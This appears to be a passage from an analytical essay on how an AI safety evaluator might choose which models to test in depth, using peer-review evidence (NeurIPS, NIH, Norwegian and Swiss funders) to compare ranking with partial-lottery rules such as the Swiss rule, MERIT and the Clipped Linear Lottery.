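Icard's most original argument is that choosing at random can help someone who cannot remember their earlier choices. In his example, a driver will pass 35 stop signs. Each skipped sign carries a 10 percent chance of a 20-unit fine, but wear on the car grows by 10 percent with every stop. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three. A driver who cannot remember earlier stops cannot follow that plan, and does better by skipping each sign with a probability of 10 percent than by always stopping or always skipping. Similarly, an evaluator that has lost track of which developers it has tested might use chance to spread its tests around. Keeping records would work better, and an evaluator that already does so has little need to randomize for this reason.

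*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for randomizing on grounds of fairness. A computer model can predict who would benefit most from a scarce good, but people may have other claims to it, such as desert or entitlement, and ranking gives some of them no chance. In the paper's simulations, giving half the places to those with the strongest claims and allocating the rest by lottery reduced the share of successful choices by less than 5 percentage points.

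This is harder to apply to AI models. A deep evaluation is more often a burden to the developer than a benefit, and the people whose interests matter most are those a dangerous model might harm. They have no reason to want the evaluator to find fewer such models. A developer with low scores might also fairly object to losing weeks of staff time while a competitor with a more worrying model is left alone. But fairness does matter when there is a tie. If two models look equally dangerous and the evaluator always tests the smaller company's, that company has a legitimate complaint, which the evaluator could resolve by tossing a coin instead.

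### Saved deliberation

Choosing well takes time. Many funding agencies have cited shorter discussions among reviewers as a reason for introducing some randomness (*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, 2026). A post on the London School of Economics' blog (LSE, 2019) suggests that with a lottery, applicants would need to submit only a brief sketch of their idea, and that a lottery could reduce the power of the small group of reviewers who now decide many researchers' futures.

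How much a lottery saves depends on who bears the cost of the selection process. The Conversation put the total cost of one Australian medical research grant scheme at about $49 million, with applicants bearing 85 percent. A lottery that eliminated every cost except the applications would save only about $7 million. Most of the potential savings would come from asking applicants for less paperwork, which a funder could do while still ranking them.

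An AI evaluator can make a similar calculation. Suppose it has already run the informative screen, and five experts would need two days to discuss which of the high scorers to test. If a deep evaluation takes four people 20 days each, or 80 working days, the 10 working days of discussion would use an eighth of the staff time needed for one slot. Testing a high scorer finds 0.37 dangerous models on average, so the discussion is worthwhile only if it raises the expected number found by more than about 0.05, from 1.84 to 1.89.

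That could justify skipping the discussion, but not ignoring the scores, which the evaluator already has. Saving time doesn't require a lottery either, because testing the high scorers in order of arrival is just as quick. However, a lottery prevents developers from exploiting the order, for instance by timing their submissions.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Icard quotes, held that any randomized method has a non-randomized counterpart that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. Whether the extra thought is worthwhile for an evaluator depends on how much it improves the results. Two days of expert discussion are worthwhile if the experts can reliably pick out the more dangerous of two models with nearly equal scores, but otherwise the discussion only delays the tests.

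## What peer review shows about ranking close candidates

Peer review provides the best evidence on whether experts can tell nearly equal candidates apart. Specialists score research papers or grant proposals, and a conference or funder accepts those it rates highest. As in AI evaluation, there are more good candidates than places, and the scores are noisy. In several experiments, separate groups have judged the same candidates, and some funders have replaced part of their ranking with a lottery.

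### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, picked about 10 percent of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the decisions on the 166 papers that completed both reviews.

| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects |
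|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 percent, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because each committee accepted fewer than 45 papers, the share of accepted papers that another committee would also accept could be between 38 percent and just over 60 percent.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared two committees' decisions on the same 882 papers. The reviewers did not know that another committee was reading the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent, and on average each rejected 50.6 percent of the papers that the other accepted.

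The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance. A paper that one committee accepted was more than twice as likely as an average paper to be accepted by the other. If each committee had accepted 22.7 percent of the papers at random, they would have rejected 77.3 percent of each other's choices.

Beygelzimer and colleagues used the committees' notes on which decisions could go either way to work out what would have happened if the conference had accepted fewer or more papers. They found that the committees would have agreed less if the standard had been higher.

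| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row covers papers that a committee recommended for a talk or other special attention. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common. The committees also considered how widely a paper would appeal, so this row probably overstates how much they disagreed about quality. Still, an evaluator that can test only one of thirty candidates should expect its choice to be much less repeatable than if it could test ten.

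Many of the disputed papers were close to the acceptance threshold. The organizers surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled these papers and received answers about 99 of the 203. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 percent, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7 percent, the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

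The experiment may slightly overstate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy seemed more likely to succeed. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, a task closer to safety screening. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Two random lists of that length would share fewer than one paper on average, so the flags did contain information. But either set of committees alone found only about half of the 42 papers that at least one set flagged. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag. An evaluator who asks experts to pick out worrying models should therefore specify in advance which results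 count as worrying.

Duplicating reviews in the 2021 experiment increased the committees' workload by about 10 percent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to estimate the noise without duplication, using nine years of ordinary review records from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With three simulated reviewers per committee, its estimate for 2021 matched the 23.0 percent that NeurIPS had measured. An evaluator could try something similar if it had several experts score each candidate separately and kept their individual scores.

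### Why reviewers disagree

The largest recent study of reviewers' disagreement covers grant applications in Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders and used 89,284 of them in their main analysis. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the average of all the reviews of an application, usually three to five.

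If one review has reliability ρ, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.23, four reviewers give a reliability of 0.54 and eleven give 0.77. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. Few funders could afford that many reviewers for each application.

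Reliability also limits validity, the correlation between the average score and any outcome. If reviewers' errors are independent, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. A reliability of 0.50 limits validity to 0.71, and 0.65 limits it to 0.81. Actual validity may be far lower, because reviewers can agree on something irrelevant. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, so that their decisions match perfectly but are worthless.

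Adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers would probably do little to reduce disagreement. In the Norwegian data, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, and removing all strictness and leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement arose from how particular reviewers read particular applications. Goldberg and colleagues also point out that statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice.

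Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than the average, perhaps because they noticed problems on which specialists differ. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less. These are associations, and the experts may have received harder applications. Still, they give some reason to think an evaluator would gain more by allowing its experts more time with each candidate's results than by finding more specialized experts.

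Reviewers' scores can differ less and still be less reliable, as two of the Norwegian funders show. On a scale of 1 to 7, a typical score was 0.54 points from the application's average at the Foundation Dam, compared with 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18, against 0.26). Dam's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.84 points, about half of Kavli's, so even small disagreements could change the order of its applications.

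### Agreement among applications that had already succeeded

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement among reviewers of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, they had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in an imitation of the agency's normal process. The reviewers showed no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

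The choice of applications made agreement unlikely. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had funded all of them, some at once and others after revision. The reviewers were therefore comparing good applications with excellent ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25 across all applications, as in the Norwegian data, and the NIH funds the best fifth. If it picked them perfectly, only 22 percent of the original variance in quality would remain among them. Reliability would fall to

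(0.25 × 0.22) / (0.25 × 0.22 + 0.75) = 0.07.

If the NIH chose by average scores with a reliability of 0.6, more of the variance would remain, and a single review would have a reliability of about 0.15. With only 25 applications, an estimate near zero would be unsurprising in either case. The experiment therefore shows how little reviewers agree about proposals that are all good, not whether they can tell good proposals from bad ones. Comparing good proposals is closer to what an evaluator faces after applying a threshold.

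*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), from the same research group, found that discussion can create a misleading consensus. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Discussion brought members of a panel into agreement with each other but no closer to other panels. On 24 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite decisions.

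An evaluator's experts should therefore score the candidates separately before discussing them, because agreement among five colleagues after a meeting may be little better than one opinion.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* suggests that reviewers agree more easily about weak applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 percent of cases for poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because two reviewers will often agree on a rejection by chance when most applications fail. At NeurIPS in 2021, committees agreed with 85 percent of each other's rejections and 49 percent of each other's acceptances, but random decisions would have given 77 and 23 percent. Compared with chance, the committees' decisions were at least as informative about the papers they accepted as about those they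 rejected.

### Do better scores predict better results?

Agreement among reviewers matters less than whether the projects they rate highly turn out better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* compares two analyses of NIH grants that seem to contradict each other. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where a lower number is better.

The earlier analysis, published in 2015, covered more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The analysis adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers were apparently not just rewarding well-known applicants.

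Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds anything worse. Scores explained only about 1 percent of the variance in citations. A grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a guess. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17 percent produced no citations.

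Fang and colleagues may have found a weak link between scores and citations partly because of range restriction, since they removed the grants with the worst scores. The standard deviation of the scores was 10.2 points in the full data but only about 5.6 in their subset. Their results correspond to a correlation of about 0.09 between better scores and more citations. Correcting for the narrower range raises this to about 0.16.

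But the correlation in the full data is lower, at roughly 0.09. Before any adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6 percent fewer citations, which is about 54 citations given the average of 291 per grant. Dividing 54 by the standard deviation of citations, 574, gives the correlation. The two analyses therefore found almost the same weak relationship and described it differently. Group averages can differ by 15 percent even when scores explain 1 percent of the variance, because grants with identical scores differ so much in their citations.

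Range restriction probably matters more for comparing funded with unfunded applications, which neither analysis could do. Across all applications, percentile scores are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 29. If citations fell in a straight line over that range, a correlation of 0.09 among funded grants would imply about 0.25 among all applications. The true correlation may be lower, because the 2015 analysis found that the relationship was steepest among the best scores. Nobody can check this estimate, because unfunded projects produce no results from the grant.

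Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers cannot usefully rank applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. But they tested this by looking for scores at which grants did significantly better than grants at every worse score, including the next one. Such a demanding test could easily miss a gradual trend over the whole range.

Their own figures also suggest that the scores have some predictive value. Citations fell by an average of 9.6 for each percentile point by which the score worsened. Choosing the best-scoring third of these grants rather than a random third would improve the average score by about 6 points, which corresponds to roughly 60 more citations per grant, or about a fifth of the average. Some of this difference may be spurious, because citations became more common over the years while funding became more competitive, so later grants tended to have both more citations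 and better scores. Much of it may also come from the grants with the very best scores.

Their analysis leads to the proposal that reviewers identify the top 20 percent of applications and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them. This would save time only if reviewers stopped scoring them so finely.

### Quality scores and later citations at NeurIPS

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

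Range restriction could account for part of this difference too. Accepted papers fill roughly the top quarter of the scores, a narrower range than the bottom three-quarters. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.30 among all papers and about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors lower, so chance could explain the rest. The comparison is also imperfect because Cortes and Lawrence could not trace 584 of the rejected papers, and because appearing at a famous conference may attract citations.

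The reviewers also scored whether a paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. Among accepted papers, the impact score's correlation with citations was 0.16, and the confidence score's was 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers made reviewers more confident and were also easier for other researchers to use.

The correlation between the two committees was 0.55 for quality scores and only 0.27 for impact scores, yet the impact scores predicted citations better. A less repeatable measure can therefore be more valid. An evaluator that has used one screen to set the threshold should try other measures for ranking the candidates, even somewhat noisier ones. It should check them on new models before relying on them, since the measure that performs best in one set of data may have done so by luck.

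A ranking that works on average can still miss the most important case. Some rejected papers later received thousands of citations, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. However, citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth, and reviewers were not trying to predict them when they scored quality.

### Who applies when funders draw lots

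New Zealand's Health Research Council began using a lottery in 2013, and funders in Switzerland, Germany, Ireland and Britain have since adopted their own. Most remove proposals below a quality threshold, then choose randomly among the rest, though the Swiss choose randomly only among proposals near the funding line.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its small research grants in 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the grants are then drawn at random from those that pass. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 60 percent passed the Fellows' check in each round.

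Applications can rise after a rule change for unrelated reasons, such as growing interest in all research grants. To account for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in applications for small grants with the change in two British Academy fellowship schemes. The switch to partial randomisation brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with a disproportionately large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers.

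This design can support a causal claim if the schemes would otherwise have followed similar trends. The estimate would be wrong if something else had made small grants more attractive at the same time, or if researchers had switched from the fellowships to the small grants. But an increase this large is hard to attribute entirely to other causes.

### Workload and fairness

The British Academy wanted to reduce the burden on its assessors, and the head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, said the trial had done so. Neither published how many hours were saved. With nearly twice as many applications, assessors must spend about 45 percent less time on each one to keep their total time the same. Applicants may also lose time overall. If 60 percent of 1,100 applications pass, about 660 enter the draw, compared with 360 if the same share of 600 had passed. With a fixed number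 of grants, each applicant in the larger draw has a little over half the chance of winning that they would have had in the smaller one.

The mix of successful applicants also changed. Before the lottery, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13 percent of applications and won 11 percent of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19 percent and won 17 percent. Black or Black British researchers' share of applications rose from 3 to 4 percent, and their share of awards rose from 2 to 3 percent. Most of the change in awards therefore reflects who applied. For Asian researchers, the ratio of award share to application share rose only from 0.85 to 0.89. The percentages for Black researchers are too small and too rounded for a useful comparison.

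These figures cannot show whether the earlier reviewers were biased. A lottery gives everyone who passes the threshold the same chance, but assessors can still be biased when they decide who passes. Publishing the pass rate for each group would therefore help.

People who take part in a lottery do not always consider it fair. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) examines a trial at the University of Leeds. Reviewers placed six of the 26 eligible applications in the upper middle of the range, and a draw gave one of those six the available money. Applicants, reviewers and moderators reported modest gains in efficiency and in reducing bias, or at least the perception of it. They also worried that the method was blunt, unfair or a threat to quality. The trial was too small to show whether a lottery improves decisions.

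### Effects on research quality

New Zealand's lottery allows a comparison of funded and unfunded researchers, but it is the lottery most likely to be mistaken for a test of ranking against chance. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) reports on 88 researchers whose proposals had passed an initial review and who were followed for an average of 3.8 years. Because a draw decided who received money, the winners and losers should have been similar in other respects. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95 percent interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

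The experiment was randomized, so it supports a causal claim about the effect of winning a grant. But everyone in the study had entered the same lottery, so the results do not show whether a panel ranking the same proposals would have chosen better ones than the lottery did. The results are also too imprecise to show that funding made no difference, since they are compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to nearly 40 percent more.

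Data from such a lottery could help answer the other question if the funder kept its reviewers' scores. The funder could check whether winning projects with higher scores did better than those with lower scores. The lottery would pick winners from the whole range of scores above the threshold, so range restriction would affect this comparison less than it affected the NIH data.

A funder could test ranking directly by randomly dividing applications into two groups, choosing projects by rank in one and by lottery in the other, and then comparing the results of the funded projects. The difference would probably be small. If scores have a correlation of 0.09 with results and the funder supports a third of the proposals, ranking should improve the average result by about 0.1 standard deviations. The funder would need about 1,700 funded projects under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of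 detecting that difference at the usual significance level. It might then have to wait years for the results.

The British Academy's lottery also has not shown whether lotteries choose better research than ranking does. Its grants last up to two years, and the Academy said in 2025 that three years had been too short for a full analysis of research outcomes. Peer review so far provides good evidence that reviewers disagree about close candidates and fairly good evidence that a lottery can attract more applicants, but no direct evidence that either method chooses better research.

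### What carries over to AI models

Agreement near a cutoff should also be low when screening AI models, because range restriction affects automated scores as well as human ones. The size of the problem may be quite different, since an automated screen can repeat a test thousands of times, whereas a grant panel usually has three to five opinions. The peer-review figures are most relevant when an evaluator asks experts to interpret the results and choose among the leading candidates.

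A wrong choice can do more harm in safety evaluation than in peer review. An unfunded project does not proceed on that grant, and its applicants can apply elsewhere. Of the 680 rejected NeurIPS papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 later appeared in other venues. If a funder picks the weaker of two projects, the loss is the difference in value between them. But an AI model that misses a deep evaluation may still go on sale, and there may be no other evaluator to catch the danger, so the mistake can allow all the harm that a test would have prevented. Even a small improvement in ranking is therefore more valuable in safety evaluation, provided the developer will act on what the evaluator finds.

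After release, an evaluator can also sometimes learn about its mistakes. A funder never sees what a rejected project would have produced with its money, but if a model that wasn't deeply evaluated causes a serious incident, the evaluator can check the screening record to see why the model scored low. The evaluator will learn only about harms that someone notices, so incidents can't replace deep evaluations of some low-scoring models.

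Safety evaluators also look for danger, whereas peer reviewers look for merit. Merit may take years to appear, and researchers may never agree on it. Some dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a test network, are easier to establish, so an evaluator may be able to measure the validity of its screen within months. But serious dangers may be rare, and a screen that predicts the average level of a capability well can still miss the one model with an unusual skill. The NeurIPS ethics flags are a warning, because two groups of reviewers looking for uncommon problems produced almost entirely different lists.

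The benefits that funders have reported from lotteries mostly do not apply to choosing models for deep evaluation. Researchers want grants, so a simpler and apparently fairer process attracts more applicants. Developers have much less reason to seek a deep evaluation, so a lottery would not give an evaluator more models to choose from. It also would not save much work, since an evaluator with fifteen candidates has far fewer to compare than a funder with 1,100 applications.

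A trial is also harder to run when few models get deep evaluations. In the earlier example with a validity of 0.42 among the candidates, ranking raised the average true risk of the tested models by 0.43 standard deviations. That is more than four times the likely difference for NIH grants, but detecting it would take about 85 deep evaluations under each rule. An evaluator that completes fifteen a year would need more than eleven years, and both the models and the screen would change in that time.

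An evaluator could more easily copy the first part of the NeurIPS experiment. Suppose it has fifteen candidates and four slots. Two teams of experts receive the same screening results and each pick four models without talking to each other. If they picked at random, they would share about one model on average, and they would share three or more only about 3 percent of the time. Three or four shared picks would therefore be good evidence that the teams are responding to the same information, though that information could still be misleading. One shared pick would be a reason to doubt that the experts' ranking adds much, but a single trial this small could not settle it. The evaluator could repeat the exercise each time it fills its slots and combine the results, which would take a few days of a second team's time.

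## Rules that combine ranking with chance

When experts scoring the candidate models agree on some but not others, an evaluator can give slots to the models they agree on and assign the remaining slots by lottery. This is called a *partial lottery*. Research funders and computer scientists have designed several versions, which differ in which candidates enter the draw and in whether they all have the same chance of being picked.

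Suppose an evaluator has six models but can give only two of them a deep evaluation. It represents what it knows about each model's risk as an interval on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8–10 | 9 |
| B | 6–9 | 7.5 |
| C | 5–7.8 | 6.4 |
| D | 5–7 | 6 |
| E | 2–4 | 3 |
| F | 1–3 | 2 |

The midpoint of each interval is the point estimate, or best single guess. As in the worst-case reasoning described earlier, one model is clearly riskier than another only if their intervals do not overlap. A is clearly riskier than C, because C's interval ends at 7.8, below the start of A's, but either A or B could be riskier than the other. Ranking by midpoint picks A and B.

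### A lottery above a threshold

Under the rule that most funders use, a threshold of 5 removes E and F, leaving A, B, C and D each with a 50% chance of a slot.

A therefore gets no slot half the time. The slots then go to two of B, C and D, and every such pair includes a model that is clearly less risky than A. Goldberg and colleagues call a rule *ex post valid* if this can never happen. They argue that neither a funder nor its applicants would accept a clearly weaker proposal winning while a clearly stronger one lost.

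An AI evaluator has a more practical reason never to choose C over A. A draw makes sense when the evaluator cannot tell which model is riskier, but it can tell that A is riskier than C. Moving C's slot to A finds at least as many of the two riskiest models, wherever the true risks lie within the intervals. If A's developer would add safeguards even without the evaluation, though, the intervals should describe the value of testing each model instead of its risk.

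### The Swiss rule

For an evaluator with two slots, the rule of the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) works as follows:

1. Rank the models by point estimate and draw a line at the second-highest estimate.
2. Give a slot to every model whose interval lies entirely above the line.
3. Reject every model whose interval lies entirely below it.
4. Draw lots for the remaining slots among the models whose intervals contain the line.

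In the example, the line is at B's midpoint, 7.5. A gets a slot because its interval starts at 8. D, E and F get no slot. The intervals of B and C contain 7.5, so each has a one-half chance of the second slot. The rule is ex post valid because all the intervals in the draw contain the line and therefore overlap.

The SNSF applies the rule to estimated ranks instead of raw scores. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, treat each score as a mixture of the proposal's quality, the assessor's strictness and noise. They then calculate an expected rank for each proposal:

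expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other is better.

The five candidates in the twelve-model example scored 78, 71, 68, 66 and 63, with noise of 5 points. Their expected ranks are 1.3, 2.5, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.3. The second and third candidates are only 0.7 of a rank apart because their order has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten assessors, Heyard and colleagues' preferred model had a mean squared rank error of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for simple averages. As in Goldberg and colleagues' simulation, the improvement comes from the statistical model rather than from drawing lots.

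The SNSF chose 50 percent intervals, which have only an even chance of containing the true rank. Heyard and colleagues call this "a political choice" to keep the draws small. When they applied the method to fellowship applications from February 2020, three of the five panels needed no draw. In each of the other two, four proposals competed for two fellowships. The SNSF first drew lots for its main project grants in March 2021, and the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals, according to its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*.

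Under the SNSF's *Unified Evaluation Procedure (UEP)*, panels draw lots only if there is too little money to fund the whole group of similar proposals. Someone puts each proposal's number in an opaque capsule and draws the capsules from a clear bowl while a camera records it. The decision letter tells applicants whether the draw decided their case. A Swiss court ruling from 2011 requires such procedures to be transparent and credible. An AI evaluator could copy this procedure at almost no cost, and the recording would help it answer any developer who suspected favouritism.

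### MERIT

Goldberg and colleagues turned their worst-case reasoning into a rule called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k). It sets each candidate's chance of selection to maximise the expected number of true top candidates selected in the worst case the intervals allow. It does not use the intervals' midpoints.

In the example, only B could be riskier than A, so A must be one of the two riskiest models. The other could be B, C or D. It would be D if, for instance, D's true risk were 7, B's 6 and C's 5. Let a, b, c and d be the four models' chances of a slot. If the two riskiest models are A and D, the expected number found is a + d. The evaluator therefore wants to maximise

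a + min(b, c, d),

where the four chances add up to 2 and none exceeds 1. The solution is to give A a certain slot and B, C and D a one-third chance each. Whichever of the three is truly second, the evaluator finds 1.33 of the top two on average.

The other rules guarantee only 1.00. Ranking finds only A if C or D is truly second, and the Swiss rule finds only A if D is truly second. The threshold lottery gives each of the top two models a one-half chance of being selected, whichever models they are.

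With more candidates, there may be too many possible top groups to list. MERIT's algorithm starts with a few of them, finds the best selection odds for those groups, and checks whether some other group would give a worse result. If so, it adds that group and solves the problem again. A last step shifts selection odds from clearly worse candidates to clearly better ones, which makes the rule ex post valid without weakening the guarantee. The algorithm took less than five minutes on a 2019 laptop for more than 11,000 papers.

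### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Under the Swiss rule and MERIT, a model's chance can jump when the end of an interval moves slightly. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, from May 2026, proposes the Clipped Linear Lottery to prevent this. It works directly from scores:

chance of a slot = slope × score + constant.

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The evaluator chooses the slope, then sets the constant so that the chances add up to the number of slots. With a slope of 1/3 in the example, the constant is −1.88. A's result is 1.12, so A is certain to get a slot. B has a 62 percent chance, C 26 percent and D 12 percent, while E and F have none. A steeper slope brings the rule closer to ranking, and a flatter one brings it closer to an equal lottery.

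Drawing models with unequal chances takes only one random number. The evaluator lays the chances end to end on a line, so that A occupies 0 to 1, B 1 to 1.62, C 1.62 to 1.88 and D 1.88 to 2. It picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and selects the models at that point and one unit further along. A start of 0.70 selects A and C.

### What the guarantee costs

The table compares the rules on the six models. The last column is based on the assumptions that the models' risks are independent and that every value within an interval is equally likely. Under these assumptions, B has a 77 percent chance of being one of the two riskiest models, C has an 18 percent chance and D has a 5 percent chance.

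| Rule | A | B | C | D | Top two found, worst case | Top two found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Lottery above 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swiss rule | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| MERIT | 100% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 1/3 | 100% | 62% | 26% | 12% | 1.12 | 1.53 |

Compared with ranking, MERIT improves the worst case by a third of a model but finds 0.44 fewer of the top two models on average. If the evaluator trusts these probabilities, the earlier proof about fixed rules implies that no lottery can beat the best fixed choice on average. MERIT is meant for an evaluator that trusts only the ends of the intervals. The threshold lottery is the hardest to defend, since MERIT does better in both columns.

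Goldberg and colleagues compared the rules' worst cases using real reviews of 353 Swiss grant proposals, 4,035 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2024 and 11,520 submissions to ICLR in 2025. They formed the intervals in several ways, and MERIT's guaranteed share of the true top candidates was up to 19 percentage points higher than the Swiss rule's. MERIT maximises this guaranteed share by design, so only the size of the gap is informative.

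How much the rules left to chance depended heavily on the intervals. With the SNSF's own intervals, both rules drew lots for less than 4 percent of the grant proposals. With intervals from a simple statistical model of the NeurIPS reviews, both drew lots for more than a quarter of the papers. The Swiss rule gave each of those papers a 20 percent chance of being selected, while MERIT gave them chances ranging from 16 to 83 percent.

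### How small changes move the chances

Suppose new results lower the top of C's interval from 7.8 to 7.4. The interval no longer contains the line at 7.5, so C's chance under the Swiss rule falls from 50 percent to zero. C's midpoint falls by 0.2, which lowers its chance under the Clipped Linear Lottery from 26 to 21 percent. The odds under MERIT stay the same.

But under MERIT, too, a small change in an interval can abruptly change a model's chance of selection. If the top of C's interval rises from 7.8 to 8.1, C might be riskier than A, and B and C could be the top two. The best possible guarantee then falls to 1.00, and D's chance of selection falls from one-third to zero, although nothing about D has changed.

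*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* measured such jumps on real reviews. For the two conferences, it simulated choosing accepted papers for talks. With a tenth of the candidates selected, it tried every possible one-point change to a single review and kept the change with the largest total effect. The table shows how many percentage points that change moved the most affected candidate's chance of selection.

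| Reviews | Scale | MERIT | Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 1 to 10 | 31 | 53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 1 to 10 | 32 | 63 |
| Swiss grants | 1 to 6 | 47 | 92 |

With a third of the NeurIPS papers selected under MERIT, a one-point change in score changed a paper's chance of selection by 85 percentage points. These are the worst cases found, and most changes would matter less. Some papers had only three reviews, so one review could shift an interval considerably. An AI model's average over several hundred automated tasks would hardly change if one result did, but an average of three experts' judgements could change as much as a paper's score.

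The Clipped Linear Lottery limits these jumps. When one score changes, no model's chance of selection can change by more than the slope times that change. With a slope of 1/3, a change of 0.1 in a score moves any chance by at most 3.3 percentage points. The lottery loses some quality compared with ranking. The midpoints of the two models chosen by ranking total 16.5, while those of the lottery's two models total 16.0 on average. For any six scores at this slope, the loss is at most 1 point.

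### Other odd results

Goldberg and colleagues also checked the rules against basic requirements, including that an extra slot should never reduce a candidate's chance of selection. MERIT fails this requirement in the six-model example. With one slot, only A or B could be the riskiest model, so each has a one-half chance. With two slots, A is certain to be selected and B's chance falls to one-third. In the real Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 75 to 52 percent. Adding slots never lowers a candidate's chance under the Clipped Linear Lottery if the slope stays the same.

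Second, a tiny change should not turn a pure ranking into an equal lottery. Suppose ten models compete for three slots. Three have intervals of 0 to 2, and seven have intervals of 0 to 0.9. The Swiss line is at 1, so the first three get the slots. If one of those three intervals shrinks to 0 to 1.8, the line drops to 0.9, every interval contains it, and each model has a 30 percent chance of a slot. Under MERIT, a tiny change cannot cause this switch if there are at least two slots and at least two models will miss out.

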